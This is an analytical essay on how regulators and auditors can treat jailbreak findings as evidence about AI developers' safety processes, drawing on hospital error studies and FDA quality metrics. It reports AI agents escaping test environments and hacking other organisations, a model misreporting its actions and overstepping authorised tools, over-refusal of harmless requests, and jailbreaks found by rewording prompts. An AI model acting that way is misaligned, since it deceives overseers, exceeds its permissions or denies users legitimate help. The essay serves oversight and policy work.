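If this standard became permanent, it would keep every model off the market. Anthropic made this objection on the day of the directive, and a mathematical proof supports it. The proof, published in June by the NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev and summarised by Resilient Cyber, shows that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. The result matters for models that have to be useful, since a model that refused everything would have no jailbreaks. The proof doesn't show that jailbreaks must be easy to find, so a rule based on the effort needed to find them could still work.

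Under the government's standard, the finding would provide almost no evidence about upstream work. If every developer's model has some bypass, careful and careless developers both fail, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

Anthropic held that only universal jailbreaks, or narrow ones that unlock real harm, should cause serious concern. It thought Amazon's method had reached only into the safety margin. On this account, the early decision to have a wide margin worked, because getting into it exposed nothing dangerous.

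"Routine defensive cybersecurity work" fits most of the evidence, but it is a generous description of the whole finding. Anthropic's July list of what Fable 5 should refuse includes exploit development as a high-risk activity, and Anthropic adds that it blocks automatic exploit generation. At least one output seems to have crossed that line, even if weaker models could have produced it.

A developer could also call almost any jailbreak minor if it set the limits of the margin after the jailbreak was found. Anthropic had said at launch that it expected narrow jailbreaks, which helps its case. But it published the detailed list only after the government had lifted the controls, so outsiders could not have used it to classify Amazon's finding in June.

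Moussouris rejected the requirement, arguing that Fable 5 was right to help because defenders every day fix flaws, explain why the repairs matter and test that they work. By that reasoning, Fable 5's mistake was its earlier refusal to review the code. A test that confirms a repair often has to trigger the original flaw, which may be why the two sides disagreed about whether the script was a test or an exploit.

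Moussouris had dealt with a badly written requirement before. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls, added "intrusion software" to its controls and defined it so broadly that they accidentally covered researchers reporting flaws to the companies that could fix them. Moussouris served on the US expert group that spent years renegotiating the agreement and eventually won exemptions for defensive work.

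Luta Security also predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defence. The first claim was too strong, because Anthropic's retrained filter blocks the technique almost every time. The second seems right, because the filter also flags more harmless requests, though Anthropic hasn't said how many more.

If Moussouris is right, the episode is still evidence about upstream work, but it suggests that Anthropic was too cautious. An auditor would want to know why Anthropic built a filter that refused such an ordinary request, and whether it had asked any defenders to try the model first.

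### What the change of wording shows

The most informative detail for an auditor may be that Fable 5 refused one request and accepted another for much the same job. A developer can look for this weakness early by rewording every blocked request in ordinary ways and checking whether the filter treats the versions alike. If Anthropic never did this, its early testing had a gap, even if the result was harmless. If it did and chose to let repair requests through because programmers routinely make them, the inconsistency was deliberate. Neither Anthropic nor the government has published anything that settles which it was.

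Other evidence about Anthropic's preparation is mostly favourable. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards by moving staff from other teams. That is a serious commitment, though its timing also suggests that the work had been behind where Anthropic wanted it.

The results in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* also favour Fable 5, although FAR.AI may have tested the retrained filter instead of the launch version. Even so, the government appears to have withdrawn one of the better defended models and left ones with much weaker defences on sale.

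### Unsafe help and needless refusal

A model can fail by giving dangerous help or by refusing harmless requests, much as a machined part can fall outside an upper or a lower limit. Cpk, an index of process capability, accounts for both limits. Adjusting a filter to reduce one kind of failure makes the other more likely.

Where to put the boundary depends on the costs. Let P be the chance that a request is harmful, H the cost of helping with a harmful request and R the cost of refusing a harmless one. Blocking does less damage than answering if

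P × H > (1 − P) × R

which is the same as

P > R / (R + H)

Suppose 1% of requests to repair a certain kind of code come from attackers. Someone who thinks helping an attacker is 1,000 times as bad as turning away a programmer should block any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful, including these. Someone who thinks it is only ten times as bad should set the threshold at about 9% and allow them. The two could agree on every fact about the model and still disagree about whether its answer was a defect. Much of the dispute between the government and Moussouris may have been of this kind.

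Upstream work matters because it can improve both error rates at once. Suppose a filter gives every request a suspicion score and blocks those above a threshold. The scores of harmless requests follow a normal distribution with mean 0, and those of harmful ones follow a normal distribution with mean 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. A better filter separates them further, giving harmful requests a mean of 4:

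| Filter | Threshold | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary, with a wider margin | 0.5 | 31% | 0.6% |
| Better | 1.5 | 6.7% | 0.6% |

A developer can widen the margin in an afternoon by changing one number. Building the better filter may take months of collecting examples, training and testing. Both miss the same share of harmful requests, and the difference between them appears only in the refusals, so an auditor who looked only at successful jailbreaks could not tell them apart.

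Anthropic seems to have done some of both with Fable 5, and its users noticed the margin. On 10 June, the day after the launch, Fortune (2026) quoted Anthropic's warning that users might see more false positives while it refined its filters. The Resilient Cyber article describes one that occurred when its author was using Fable 5 to look for recent research on jailbreaks, and the system switched to Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis's safety index counts both kinds of error and also tests whether refusals hold up under common jailbreak methods.

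The position of the boundary also affects how easy a jailbreak is to find. With the wider margin in the table, a harmless request that scores 0.6 is blocked, but a slight rewording could bring it under 0.5. The score of a clearly harmful request that starts at 4 would have to fall much further, so the easiest jailbreaks to find will tend to be the mildest.

A wider safety margin makes the model refuse many more harmless requests that fall just past the refusal boundary. This reduces the number of dangerous jailbreaks but creates more trivial ones, so a count that combines them could rise as the model gets safer. An easily found jailbreak that only gets help with a harmless request in the margin is weak evidence of poor safety work, and may even be a by-product of caution. If the same small effort gets help with ransomware, which nobody thinks the model should provide, the developer can't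 attribute the failure to where it set the boundary.

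## Who found the flaw, when, and what the developer did next

A serious jailbreak reflects worse on a developer if an outsider finds it after release than if the developer's own engineers find it first and fix it. But outsiders hear about the engineers' discoveries only if the company publishes them. A developer with a long list of known flaws may make a lot of mistakes, or it may just be good at finding them and honest about them.

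### Hospital units that recorded more errors

Amy Edmondson, who studies how organisations learn, encountered this ambiguity in a 1996 study of drug errors in hospitals. She expected units with better leadership and teamwork to have fewer errors, but found they had more.

Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* describes how Edmondson studied eight randomly selected units in two teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators read patients' charts every day, visited the units and collected confidential reports from staff. They counted preventable errors that had harmed a patient and errors that could have done so. The units' rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 errors per thousand patient days. Nurses, doctors and pharmacists separately received a questionnaire about their units, and 159 of them, a little over half, answered it.

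Units whose staff rated the nurse manager's coaching highly had more detected errors, with a rank correlation of 0.74. Detected errors correlated about as strongly with the quality of relationships in the unit and with its perceived performance. Edmondson argued that staff in the better-led units were more willing to report errors. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error rates nor the questionnaires, spent time in each unit and ranked all eight on how openly people discussed mistakes. That ranking closely matched the error rates, with one clear exception. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient described feeling "on trial".

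The relationship became slightly stronger when Edmondson allowed for how ill the patients were, so sicker patients don't seem to explain the higher rates. Drug reactions that nobody could have prevented showed no relationship with leadership. That also fits her explanation, because staff have less reason to hide a reaction that wasn't their fault.

Errors known only from voluntary reports had a correlation of 0.79 with coaching, compared with 0.31 for errors that chart review also found. This gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because with only eight units, an observed correlation of 0.31 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.8, so the true correlations may not differ. Edmondson accepted that the study could not separate actual errors from detected ones. The study shows that a well-run unit can have a high error count, but not that open units make fewer mistakes.

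Later studies often found the opposite pattern. The systematic review *Nurses' safety attitudes and their impact on patient outcomes in acute‐care hospitals* found that four of six studies of medication errors linked positive safety attitudes to fewer errors. Several relied on nurses' own impressions of how often errors happened, and nurses who think well of their unit may also believe it makes few errors. *The association between patient safety culture and adverse events* includes a study of 28 hospital units in which those that responded less punitively to errors and were more willing to report them tended to have fewer unintended events.

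Both patterns could occur if openness reduces errors and also makes people more likely to report the ones that remain. Suppose an open unit makes 50 errors and a fearful unit makes 100. Staff in the open unit record 60% of their errors, or 30. If staff in the fearful unit record 20%, the unit will have 20 errors on file and look safer than the open unit, even though it makes twice as many errors. If they record 40%, it will have 40 on file and look less safe.

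Real recording rates probably vary this much. *Relationships between nurse managers’ work activities, nurses’ job satisfaction, patient satisfaction* reports that two hospitals had nearly 10 and 15 times as many medication errors as a third. Differences in care may explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it. In *Nurses’ Perception of Safety Culture in Medical−Surgical Units in Hospitals*, half the nurses surveyed at four Saudi hospitals had reported no safety incident in the past year, possibly because they did not notice incidents or did not report them.

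Good leadership in general may not be enough to change this. *The Influence of Nursing Leadership Styles on Medication Safety* describes Farag and colleagues' survey of 144 American nurses. Inspiring leadership directly made nurses less willing to report errors, but it also improved how their units responded to errors, which made them more willing. The overall effect was not significant.

AI developers have similar reasons to leave flaws out of the record. An engineer who finds a jailbreak two weeks before launch has to tell a manager that the launch may be delayed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also cite a warning from legal scholars that developers may avoid documenting their models' risks, because people suing them could use the documents to prove negligence.

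### The escape ratio

One way to credit a developer for finding its own flaws is to calculate its escape ratio:

escape ratio = outside findings / all findings

Suppose Developers A and B each release another model. A's staff find 40 flaws and outsiders find 5 more, so the ratio of outsider-found flaws to all known flaws is 5/45, or 11%. B's staff find 5 and outsiders find 5 more, so B's ratio is 50%. Outsiders again found the same number of flaws in both models, but A's staff caught a larger share of the known flaws than B's did.

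Luck probably doesn't explain the gap. If all 55 flaws had the same independent chance of escaping, B would have at least five of the ten escapes only about 1% of the time. Related jailbreaks tend to escape together, so the actual probability is somewhat higher.

The ratio covers only the flaws someone has found. B's five escapes could be all the flaws left in its model or only five of fifty, depending on how hard outsiders searched. The ratio also measures a developer's testing more than its design. If a developer's upstream work were so good that only two flaws reached testing, and its staff found one of them, it would have the same 50% ratio as B.

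The ratio also depends on who counts as an outsider. If hired red teams do, a developer can improve its ratio by not hiring any. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic has embedded evaluators with access like that of employees. Their findings could reasonably be counted as internal or external. Developers could avoid this dispute by publishing separate counts of the flaws found by their own staff, by testers they invited in before release, and by everyone else.

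B could match A's ratio without making its model safer. If it logged 35 trivial rewordings as separate internal findings, it would have 40 internal findings and 5 outside ones, the same as A. It could also lower its ratio by suspending the accounts of people who probe its model, which would discourage outside research. If outsiders then reported one flaw instead of five, B's ratio would fall to 1/6, or 17%, but the other four flaws would still be in the product.

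An auditor can make padding harder by counting only severe flaws and treating all jailbreaks that a single fix stops as one flaw. Discouraged research is much harder to detect, because nobody keeps a record of jailbreaks that people decided not to look for.

### Why many jailbreaks go unreported

Outside researchers already have many reasons not to report the jailbreaks they find. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only developers of leading models that offer a concrete way to report one. Both pay bounties for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but researchers have to be accepted into the programs and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Under Anthropic's terms, participants may not disclose a jailbreak without the company's express consent, even after the company has fixed it.

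Someone who isn't accepted, or won't sign, has no safe way to report such a jailbreak. Posting it publicly could help attackers. Telling the developer means admitting to breaking its usage policy, and legal protections for security researchers may not cover jailbreaks.

Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. Google reasons that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, so it relies on the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these buttons and found no place to describe a method and no acknowledgement after pressing thumbs-down. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, a universal jailbreak with evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

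One unanswered email proves little about a company's usual practice, and Gleave has an interest in wider outside testing because he runs an organisation that tests models for developers. But the exclusions are in the companies' stated rules, so the evidence for them doesn't depend on anecdote.

Public counts of jailbreaks tend to be unfair to more open developers. If outsiders find 20 jailbreaks in each of two models, one developer might let researchers publish 15 once they are fixed, while the other's agreements allow only two to be published. A journalist would then count more than seven times as many jailbreaks in the first model.

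The same bias can affect comparisons within one company. After the Fable 5 withdrawal, Anthropic opened an unpaid programme for cyber jailbreaks of that model. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected companies. Anthropic has no equivalent programme for biology. If more cyber jailbreaks than biological ones become public, the difference will be poor evidence that Anthropic's cyber filter is worse.

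### Findings that stop a release

A developer's own late findings matter most when they are serious enough to stop a release. To see what a halted release implies, suppose a serious flaw reaches final testing in 10% of models when upstream work is strong and in 50% when it is weak. A strong final check stops 90% of the flawed models, and a weak one stops 20%:

| Upstream work | Final check | Chance of a halted release | Chance of a flawed release |
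|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | 9% | 1% |
| Strong | Weak | 2% | 8% |
| Weak | Strong | 45% | 5% |
| Weak | Weak | 10% | 40% |

If the four combinations are equally common, an auditor who sees either a halted release or a flawed one should be 83% sure that the upstream work was weak, because a serious flaw reached final testing in both cases. The final check was probably strong if the release was halted (82%) and probably weak if a flawed model was released (89%).

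Developers that are good at one of these tasks are probably good at the other. If every developer were either strong at both or weak at both, a halted release would barely help distinguish the two groups (9% against 10%), but a flawed release would be forty times as likely to come from a weak developer as from a strong one.

In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that OpenAI's researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. The model had regressed from its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it would continue a task without asking for permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. The model did these things without anybody attacking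 it, so neither flaw is a jailbreak, but the case still gives some evidence about OpenAI's final checks.

The final check evidently worked. OpenAI's own staff found the problems before they reached users, and the company gave up a launch that was at most weeks away.

Something also seems to have gone wrong earlier in development. OpenAI had raised its alignment thresholds, the scores a model needs on tests of whether it behaves as intended, after its models hacked the AI-hosting company Hugging Face. Higher thresholds might explain why a model failed, but not why GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, gives a possible cause. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI needed to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. If its training rewarded persistence, someone could have predicted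 the unauthorised behaviour and tested for it early.

OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes an earlier check, an alignment evaluation that can block Astra and similar models from internal use. An auditor would want to know whether GPT-6.1 Astra passed this evaluation and, if it did, what the later tests found that the evaluation had missed.

Ray (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed the decision after the Journal had reported it. Other developers may have shelved models without anyone outside the company finding out, so the public record of halted releases is probably as incomplete as the record of jailbreaks.

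Anthropic has paused model launches too. Lotz lists this among the voluntary safety practices that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined in a November essay. If a company holds a model back because its misuse filters are too weak, the final check has worked, but the earlier work on the filters has fallen short. A precautionary pause, before anyone has found a flaw, is little evidence of such a failure. An auditor would need to know what prompted the pause and what result would end it.

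A public pause also benefits the company in some ways. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic's responsible practices attract recruits and push competitors to copy those practices. Even so, delaying products is more convincing than promising to be careful, because the company loses sales.

Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment. Testers could not have found a flaw in this model, because Anthropic had not yet trained it. The delay is a change to the production process, of the kind Deming wanted manufacturers to make, rather than a failed inspection.

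### Patches and repairs

Once a developer knows about a flaw, it can block the reported prompt or find out why it worked. Hospital staff face a similar choice. *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (Edmondson, 2003) describes research on the everyday failures that nurses encounter, such as a patient being prepared unnecessarily for a colonoscopy.

Edmondson and Anita Tucker observed nurses at nine hospitals and found that they responded to failures with a quick fix 93% of the time. A nurse who ran out of supplies might take some from the next unit, which would then run short. Only 7% of responses addressed the cause, and even telling somebody who might be able to act counted. The nurses were experienced and worked at hospitals chosen for good nursing, but they barely had time to finish their required work, much like engineers with a launch in three weeks.

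A filter might miss harmful requests when they come late in a long conversation. Engineers can block the reported conversation in minutes, which will stop that jailbreak and nearly identical ones. They can retrain the filter on long conversations, which should stop most jailbreaks of this type. Or they can ask why nobody noticed the flaw, and discover that the test set dates from when most conversations were short and that nobody is responsible for updating it. Making someone responsible would also help with the next product change, which may have nothing to do with long conversations.

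The last step, root-cause analysis, can show whether the flaw had a special cause, such as one mislabelled batch of training data, or came from something built into the process, such as a schedule that leaves only a week for testing. A developer that treats a bad schedule as a one-off mistake will probably have similar flaws in its next model.

Auditors can measure the time from a report to a working repair, but a short time is not always a good sign. Retraining a filter takes longer than blocking a prompt, so ranking developers by speed would reward superficial patches. Average repair times can also leave out flaws that a developer has not fixed. A developer that repairs eight of ten flaws within two days and leaves the other two open for three months can truthfully report that every completed repair took at most two days. The share of flaws still open after 30 days, here 20%, is more informative.

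Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to publish how long each model's jailbreaks take to fix, how often they occur, and how severe they are. In their experience, developers listen to reports but set their own timetables and don't promise to act. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also dispute Google's view that repairs must be slow, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks based on a few examples.

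Whether a flaw returns is better evidence about a developer's safety process than how quickly the developer responded to it. When a class of flaw returns in a later model, the developer already knew about it. Suppose developers A and B have each released fixes for 20 classes of jailbreak, and testers try new variations of all 20 on their next models. Two classes work again on A's model and twelve on B's. Training a new model can undo old fixes, so A's two are not alarming. B's twelve suggest that it had blocked individual prompts without fixing the weaknesses behind them, or that it never retested.

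The new variations matter because B could have blocked only the original prompts. Auditors should also check competitors' models, since a type of flaw that keeps returning across the industry is poor evidence about any one developer.

Developers publish some information of this kind. Anthropic's account of the Fable 5 repair gives dates and a block rate for one flaw. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that new training techniques made the model significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer tasks. Its evidence comes from offline tests and a programme in which its own staff and outsiders look for jailbreaks, which OpenAI then fixes. A change in training is more promising than a patch because it may also stop attacks that nobody has reported. But the overall success rate of attacks could fall from, say, 10% on the old model to 3% on the new one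 even if a class of jailbreak that the developer had already repaired works again.

OpenAI has given a fuller account of its response to the Hugging Face incident, which was not a jailbreak. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the hack a week after it happened. OpenAI then added more monitoring of its agents, isolated its testing environments more thoroughly, and deactivated one of the two models involved. It also paused some training for two weeks, strengthened its alignment training, and held back some larger training runs for longer while it set stricter requirements for them. It restarted one of these runs on 28 August. These changes go well beyond a patch because they address how the models got out and why nobody noticed.

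A month later, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it exceeded its authorised tasks and sometimes turned to outside tools. This looks like a milder version of the same flaw, and suggests that OpenAI had improved its containment more than it had reduced its models' tendency to overstep. The comparison is loose, because hacking another company is far more serious than using a tool without permission, and some of the model's training may have predated the changes. OpenAI's detection seems to have improved, since this time its own researchers found the behaviour before the model reached the public.

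## How auditors and regulators could read the findings

Drug regulators have long had to judge factories partly by samples of what they make. When a tablet fails a laboratory test, the inspector also has to decide whether to trust the factory to make more.

### The US drug agency's search for a number

The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) guidance to manufacturers, *Process Validation* (2011), starts from the principle that testing alone cannot adequately assure a drug's quality, so manufacturers have to design quality in. They do this in three stages. During process design, a tablet maker might learn that damp powder makes crumbly tablets and set a humidity limit. In process qualification, it shows that the factory can make good tablets repeatedly at commercial scale. In continued verification, it keeps collecting data for as long as it makes the drug, because suppliers, machines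 and staff change.

The guidance is not binding, but manufacturers are legally required to validate their processes. Under US law, a drug counts as adulterated if its maker's methods don't meet good manufacturing practice, so the FDA can act against a factory even if every tablet passes testing. Manufacturers still have to test each batch.

The FDA also wanted to use figures to tell remotely which factories were well run. In 2015 it proposed making manufacturers report four figures, and in 2016 it cut these to three and made reporting voluntary at first. The three are the lot acceptance rate, which is the share of lots that a factory accepts, the rate at which the factory throws out failing laboratory results because it blames the measurement, and the rate of complaints about quality.

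Industry groups objected to the money and time that the FDA's quality metrics program would require. Mezher (2017), in *Industry Wants FDA to Hit the Brakes on Quality Metrics Program*, reports a generic drug association's estimate that it would cost up to $1.77 billion in the first year. FDAnews' *Industry Criticizes FDA for Underestimating Quality Metrics Collection Burden* reports that collecting the data took about 25 hours per product in an engineering society's pilot, compared with the FDA's estimate of 10.6. Both the cost estimate and the pilot figure come from groups that were resisting the plan.

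The FDA's own pilots revealed a more serious problem. In a 2022 Federal Register notice, the agency concluded that the first two rates could not distinguish well between factories, partly because they varied so little, and could point to problems that did not exist. Suppose two factories each make 50 lots a quarter, and one rejects 1% of them and the other 2%. The worse factory will still reject no lots in 36% of quarters. Citeline's *Program Participants Urge The FDA To Adopt Some Pharmaceutical Quality Metrics* reports that manufacturers in the pilots had warned against both rates, and that an FDA official admitted some of the proposed metrics were "not the best".

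The FDA then suggested letting manufacturers choose their own measures in four areas. Its examples included process capability and the repeat deviation rate, which is the share of failures whose root cause has occurred before. *Back to the drawing board for FDA's revised quality metrics plan?* (Eglovitch, 2022) describes the response. The generic drug association feared that the FDA would reward companies for submitting meaningless numbers. The engineering society thought that some factories made too few batches to calculate their process capability. Makers of biological drugs complained that a comparison would be unfair because their tests fail more often than those for simple tablets. A regulator comparing AI developers would hear all three complaints, and the one about having too little data would be even more justified.

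The FDA still describes the reporting programme as a proposal on its page *Quality Metrics for Drug Manufacturing*, and the latest step it lists there is the 2022 request for comments.

The FDA has also been trying a more direct method, a voluntary scheme in which three assessors spend up to five days examining how a site manages quality and score it against a standard rubric (Federal Register, 2026). The FDA had struggled to tell sites apart using two of its three rates, but the assessors found clear differences between the nine sites they assessed in 2024, and between different practices within the same site. All the sites were volunteers, and the notice gives no evidence that higher scores go with fewer defective drugs. An AI regulator could similarly use jailbreaks to decide which developers to examine, and then judge their safety processes from their records.

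### What AI law lets authorities see and do

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators some of the access they would need. It imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, and presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. According to CSET's summary, these developers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act specifically requires them to document their adversarial testing.

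Most of the detail is in a voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers that sign must make their safeguards robust enough to withstand jailbreaking. By the time they release a model, they normally have to give the Commission's AI Office a report that includes:

- the results of all relevant evaluations and how the developer ran them
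- the time, access and other resources that internal and external testers had
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- the developer's reasons for considering the risks acceptable, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold

The code comes close to treating a jailbreak as evidence about process. Developers must reassess their safety framework if they have reasonable grounds to think that it is inadequate or that they are not following it, for example because their safeguards have become materially less effective. An easy, severe jailbreak could plausibly count as such grounds, although a developer might argue that a flaw present since launch has not made the safeguards less effective. The developer also carries out the reassessment itself, and this part of the code does not distinguish a flaw found in ten minutes from one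 that took two months to find.

Serious incidents have their own reporting deadlines. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. A jailbreak that nobody had used to cause harm probably would not count as a serious incident.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In September, a Commission spokesman said it could also withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

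Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the first test of these powers, which concerns AI agents rather than jailbreaks. Agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that in early December the Commission was still assessing the two companies' answers to its questions, and that formal investigations could open that month or in January. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment, in which case regulators would be inferring a flaw in a process from an event. But the Act exempts research, and legal experts doubt that it covers incidents during testing. A broad exemption would be awkward for auditors, since much upstream safety work also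 happens before a model reaches the market.

American state laws rely more on developers' published commitments. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework, comply with it, and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, has similar requirements but a 72-hour reporting deadline, and was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. An ordinary jailbreak is not a critical safety incident under the California law, but if a developer had promised to try public jailbreak methods before every launch, an easily found jailbreak would be a reason to check whether it had done so. Neither law includes guidance on what a jailbreak implies about the rest of a developer's process.

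### A test that can be repeated

A regulator that wants to compare findings has to standardize how its testers search for jailbreaks. For example, it could give them 100 expert hours and 20,000 automated queries for every major release. Before testing starts, the regulator would write down which requests the model should refuse, what counts as a success, and how it will grade severity. The testers would use the full budget, even if they found a jailbreak on the first morning, and record when they made each finding and how much effort it took.

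Developers' own reports would seldom be a substitute. Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures and found only one result that gave exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the disclosures gave enough information to tell how far the trials depended on one another.

The attacks should be kept secret, or developers will prepare for them. FAR.AI held back some of the attacks used for its leaderboard, and Kaur proposes that independent bodies keep such collections under controlled access. The European code bars developers from training on outside evaluators' tests without permission. But a developer has to learn about a flaw to repair it, so an attack that works cannot stay secret for long. After each round, the regulator should replace the attacks that worked and some of the others.

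The testers should also attack a positive control, a model with a known weakness, without knowing which model is the control. A single control gives only a rough idea of how good the testers are. Even if they find the weakness in nine out of ten controls, their true success rate could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

Finally, the regulator groups together the jailbreaks that a single fix stops and counts each group as one flaw. The regulator should do the grouping itself, because the developer has an incentive to report fewer flaws.

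### Nine findings where four are usual

The regulator can now plot the number of distinct flaws for each release of one developer's models. If the flaws turn up independently at a steady rate, the count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. With an average of four findings per 100 expert hours, the usual limits of three standard deviations are

4 ± 3√4 = 4 ± 6

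or −2 to 10. A count can't be negative, so the limits run from 0 to 10.

Nine findings in the next release would be inside the limits, so they would not be a signal that anything had changed, even though a journalist could accurately write that jailbreaks had more than doubled. With this average, about 2% of releases will have nine or more findings by chance. If four developers each release three models a year, at least one of the twelve models will reach nine in almost one year out of four, even if nobody's safeguards have got worse.

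The chart is also bad at detecting real changes. If the developer's true average doubled to eight, only about 18% of its releases would have more than ten findings. Since the developer may release just a few models a year, the regulator could wait a year or two for a signal. With 400 hours of testing per release, the expected count is 16 and the limits are 16 ± 12, or 4 to 28. If the true average then doubled, the count would exceed the upper limit about 73% of the time. At $150 an hour, this testing would cost $60,000 per release, a modest sum for a leading model.

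If the average comes from 20 findings in five releases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2.4 to 6.2 per release. The upper limit would then fall between about 7 and 14, so nine findings might be a signal after all. Related flaws also tend to turn up together, which makes the counts vary more than the Poisson formula allows. For the first few years, a regulator should use the limits to avoid overreacting, but should not take a count within them as proof that nothing is wrong.

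Even a clear change in the number of findings may have more to do with the testers than the developer. Suppose a developer's previous model had four findings and its new release has 12. The regulator then runs the new attacks on an archived copy of the previous model. If this produces 11 findings, the attacks have improved and the safeguards have barely changed. The regulator therefore needs developers to keep old models and their filters in working order.

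A steady chart can still describe a terrible process, such as one that averages four severe, easily found flaws per release.

### When to examine the upstream records

A single easy, severe finding should therefore trigger an examination of the developer's records, wherever the total falls on the chart. The regulator could define such a finding as a jailbreak that gives seriously dangerous help and that a competent tester finds either within an hour or by using a method that was public well before the developer finalized its safeguards. In the earlier illustrative calculation, one easy finding raised an auditor's confidence that the process was weak from 50% to 75%, which is a good reason to ask questions but a poor basis for a fine.

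The auditor should ask for these records, with their original dates:

- the specification of what the model must refuse, and every change to it
- the threat model, and the list of public attack methods the developer knew about when it settled the safeguards
- logs of early tests, including the version, method, hours and result, and the tests that found nothing
- everything about this flaw, including who first reported it, which repairs the developer tried and why it rejected any of them
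- refusal rates for harmless requests before and after each change to the filters
- the staff, hours and computing that went into safeguards for each domain
- retests of flaws the developer had repaired in earlier models
- the launch schedule and the decision to release, including any objections from staff

Outsiders see the same jailbreak whether the developer missed it or knew about it and launched anyway, but an auditor can use the log to distinguish the two cases. Suppose the log shows that an engineer found the jailbreak six weeks before launch and retrained the filter to stop it. The new filter raised refusals of harmless chemistry questions from 3% to 19%, and an executive chose to launch with the old one. In that case, the developer's testing worked, and the auditor's disagreement is with the executive's decision. If the log instead shows that nobody tried a public method after March,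 the testing has a gap that will probably affect the next model as well.

Developers have to keep these records as they go. The European code warns that information about a serious incident may be scattered, overwritten or lost by the time anybody knows it matters.

The regulator should also examine a few randomly chosen developers that have had no easy findings. Every company has gaps in its logs and a launch that somebody objected to, so an auditor who looks only at developers with bad jailbreaks will always find a plausible explanation. If the same gaps are just as common at the other developers, they probably don't explain the jailbreak. Nobody has yet measured how much more often easy findings occur when the safety process is weak, and several years of these random examinations would provide an estimate.

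### Reading the results

| Result | What it supports | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Severe jailbreak in the first hour, by a public method | Weak safeguards, and quite possibly a weak process | Contain the flaw, then examine the upstream records |
| Severe jailbreak after 80 hours and nothing before it | Fairly strong safeguards, and little about the process | Repair it and test new variations |
| Many mild jailbreaks just inside the refusal boundary | A wide safety margin, or a badly placed one | Check how many harmless requests the model refuses |
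| Nine findings where four are usual, none both easy and severe | No clear change | Add the count to the chart |
| Twelve findings where four are usual | A change in the safeguards, the testers or the attacks | Run the new attacks on the previous model |
| No findings, and the testers broke the control | Resistance to these methods at this level of effort | Publish the hours and methods, and rotate the attacks |
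| No findings, and the testers missed the control | Very little | Repeat the test with other testers |
| A repaired flaw works again in the next model | A narrow repair or missing retests | Examine the repair and retest records |

Some results will fit more than one row. If a repaired flaw comes back, can be exploited within minutes and yields dangerous help, the regulator should contain it first and then examine all the records, not only the repair records.

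### Floors for public buyers

A government that buys AI systems can avoid most of these judgements about process by requiring suppliers to meet a minimum standard, such as FAR.AI's. If a system fails, the government can leave the supplier to work out why.

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI argues for a common minimum standard because an attacker whom one model refuses will probably try others, so safety depends heavily on the weakest capable model within reach. Making the best model twice as hard to break helps little if another can be broken for $58. A government purchasing rule can't remove the weak model from the market, but it can deprive the developer of some large customers. It won't affect a developer that doesn't want government contracts.

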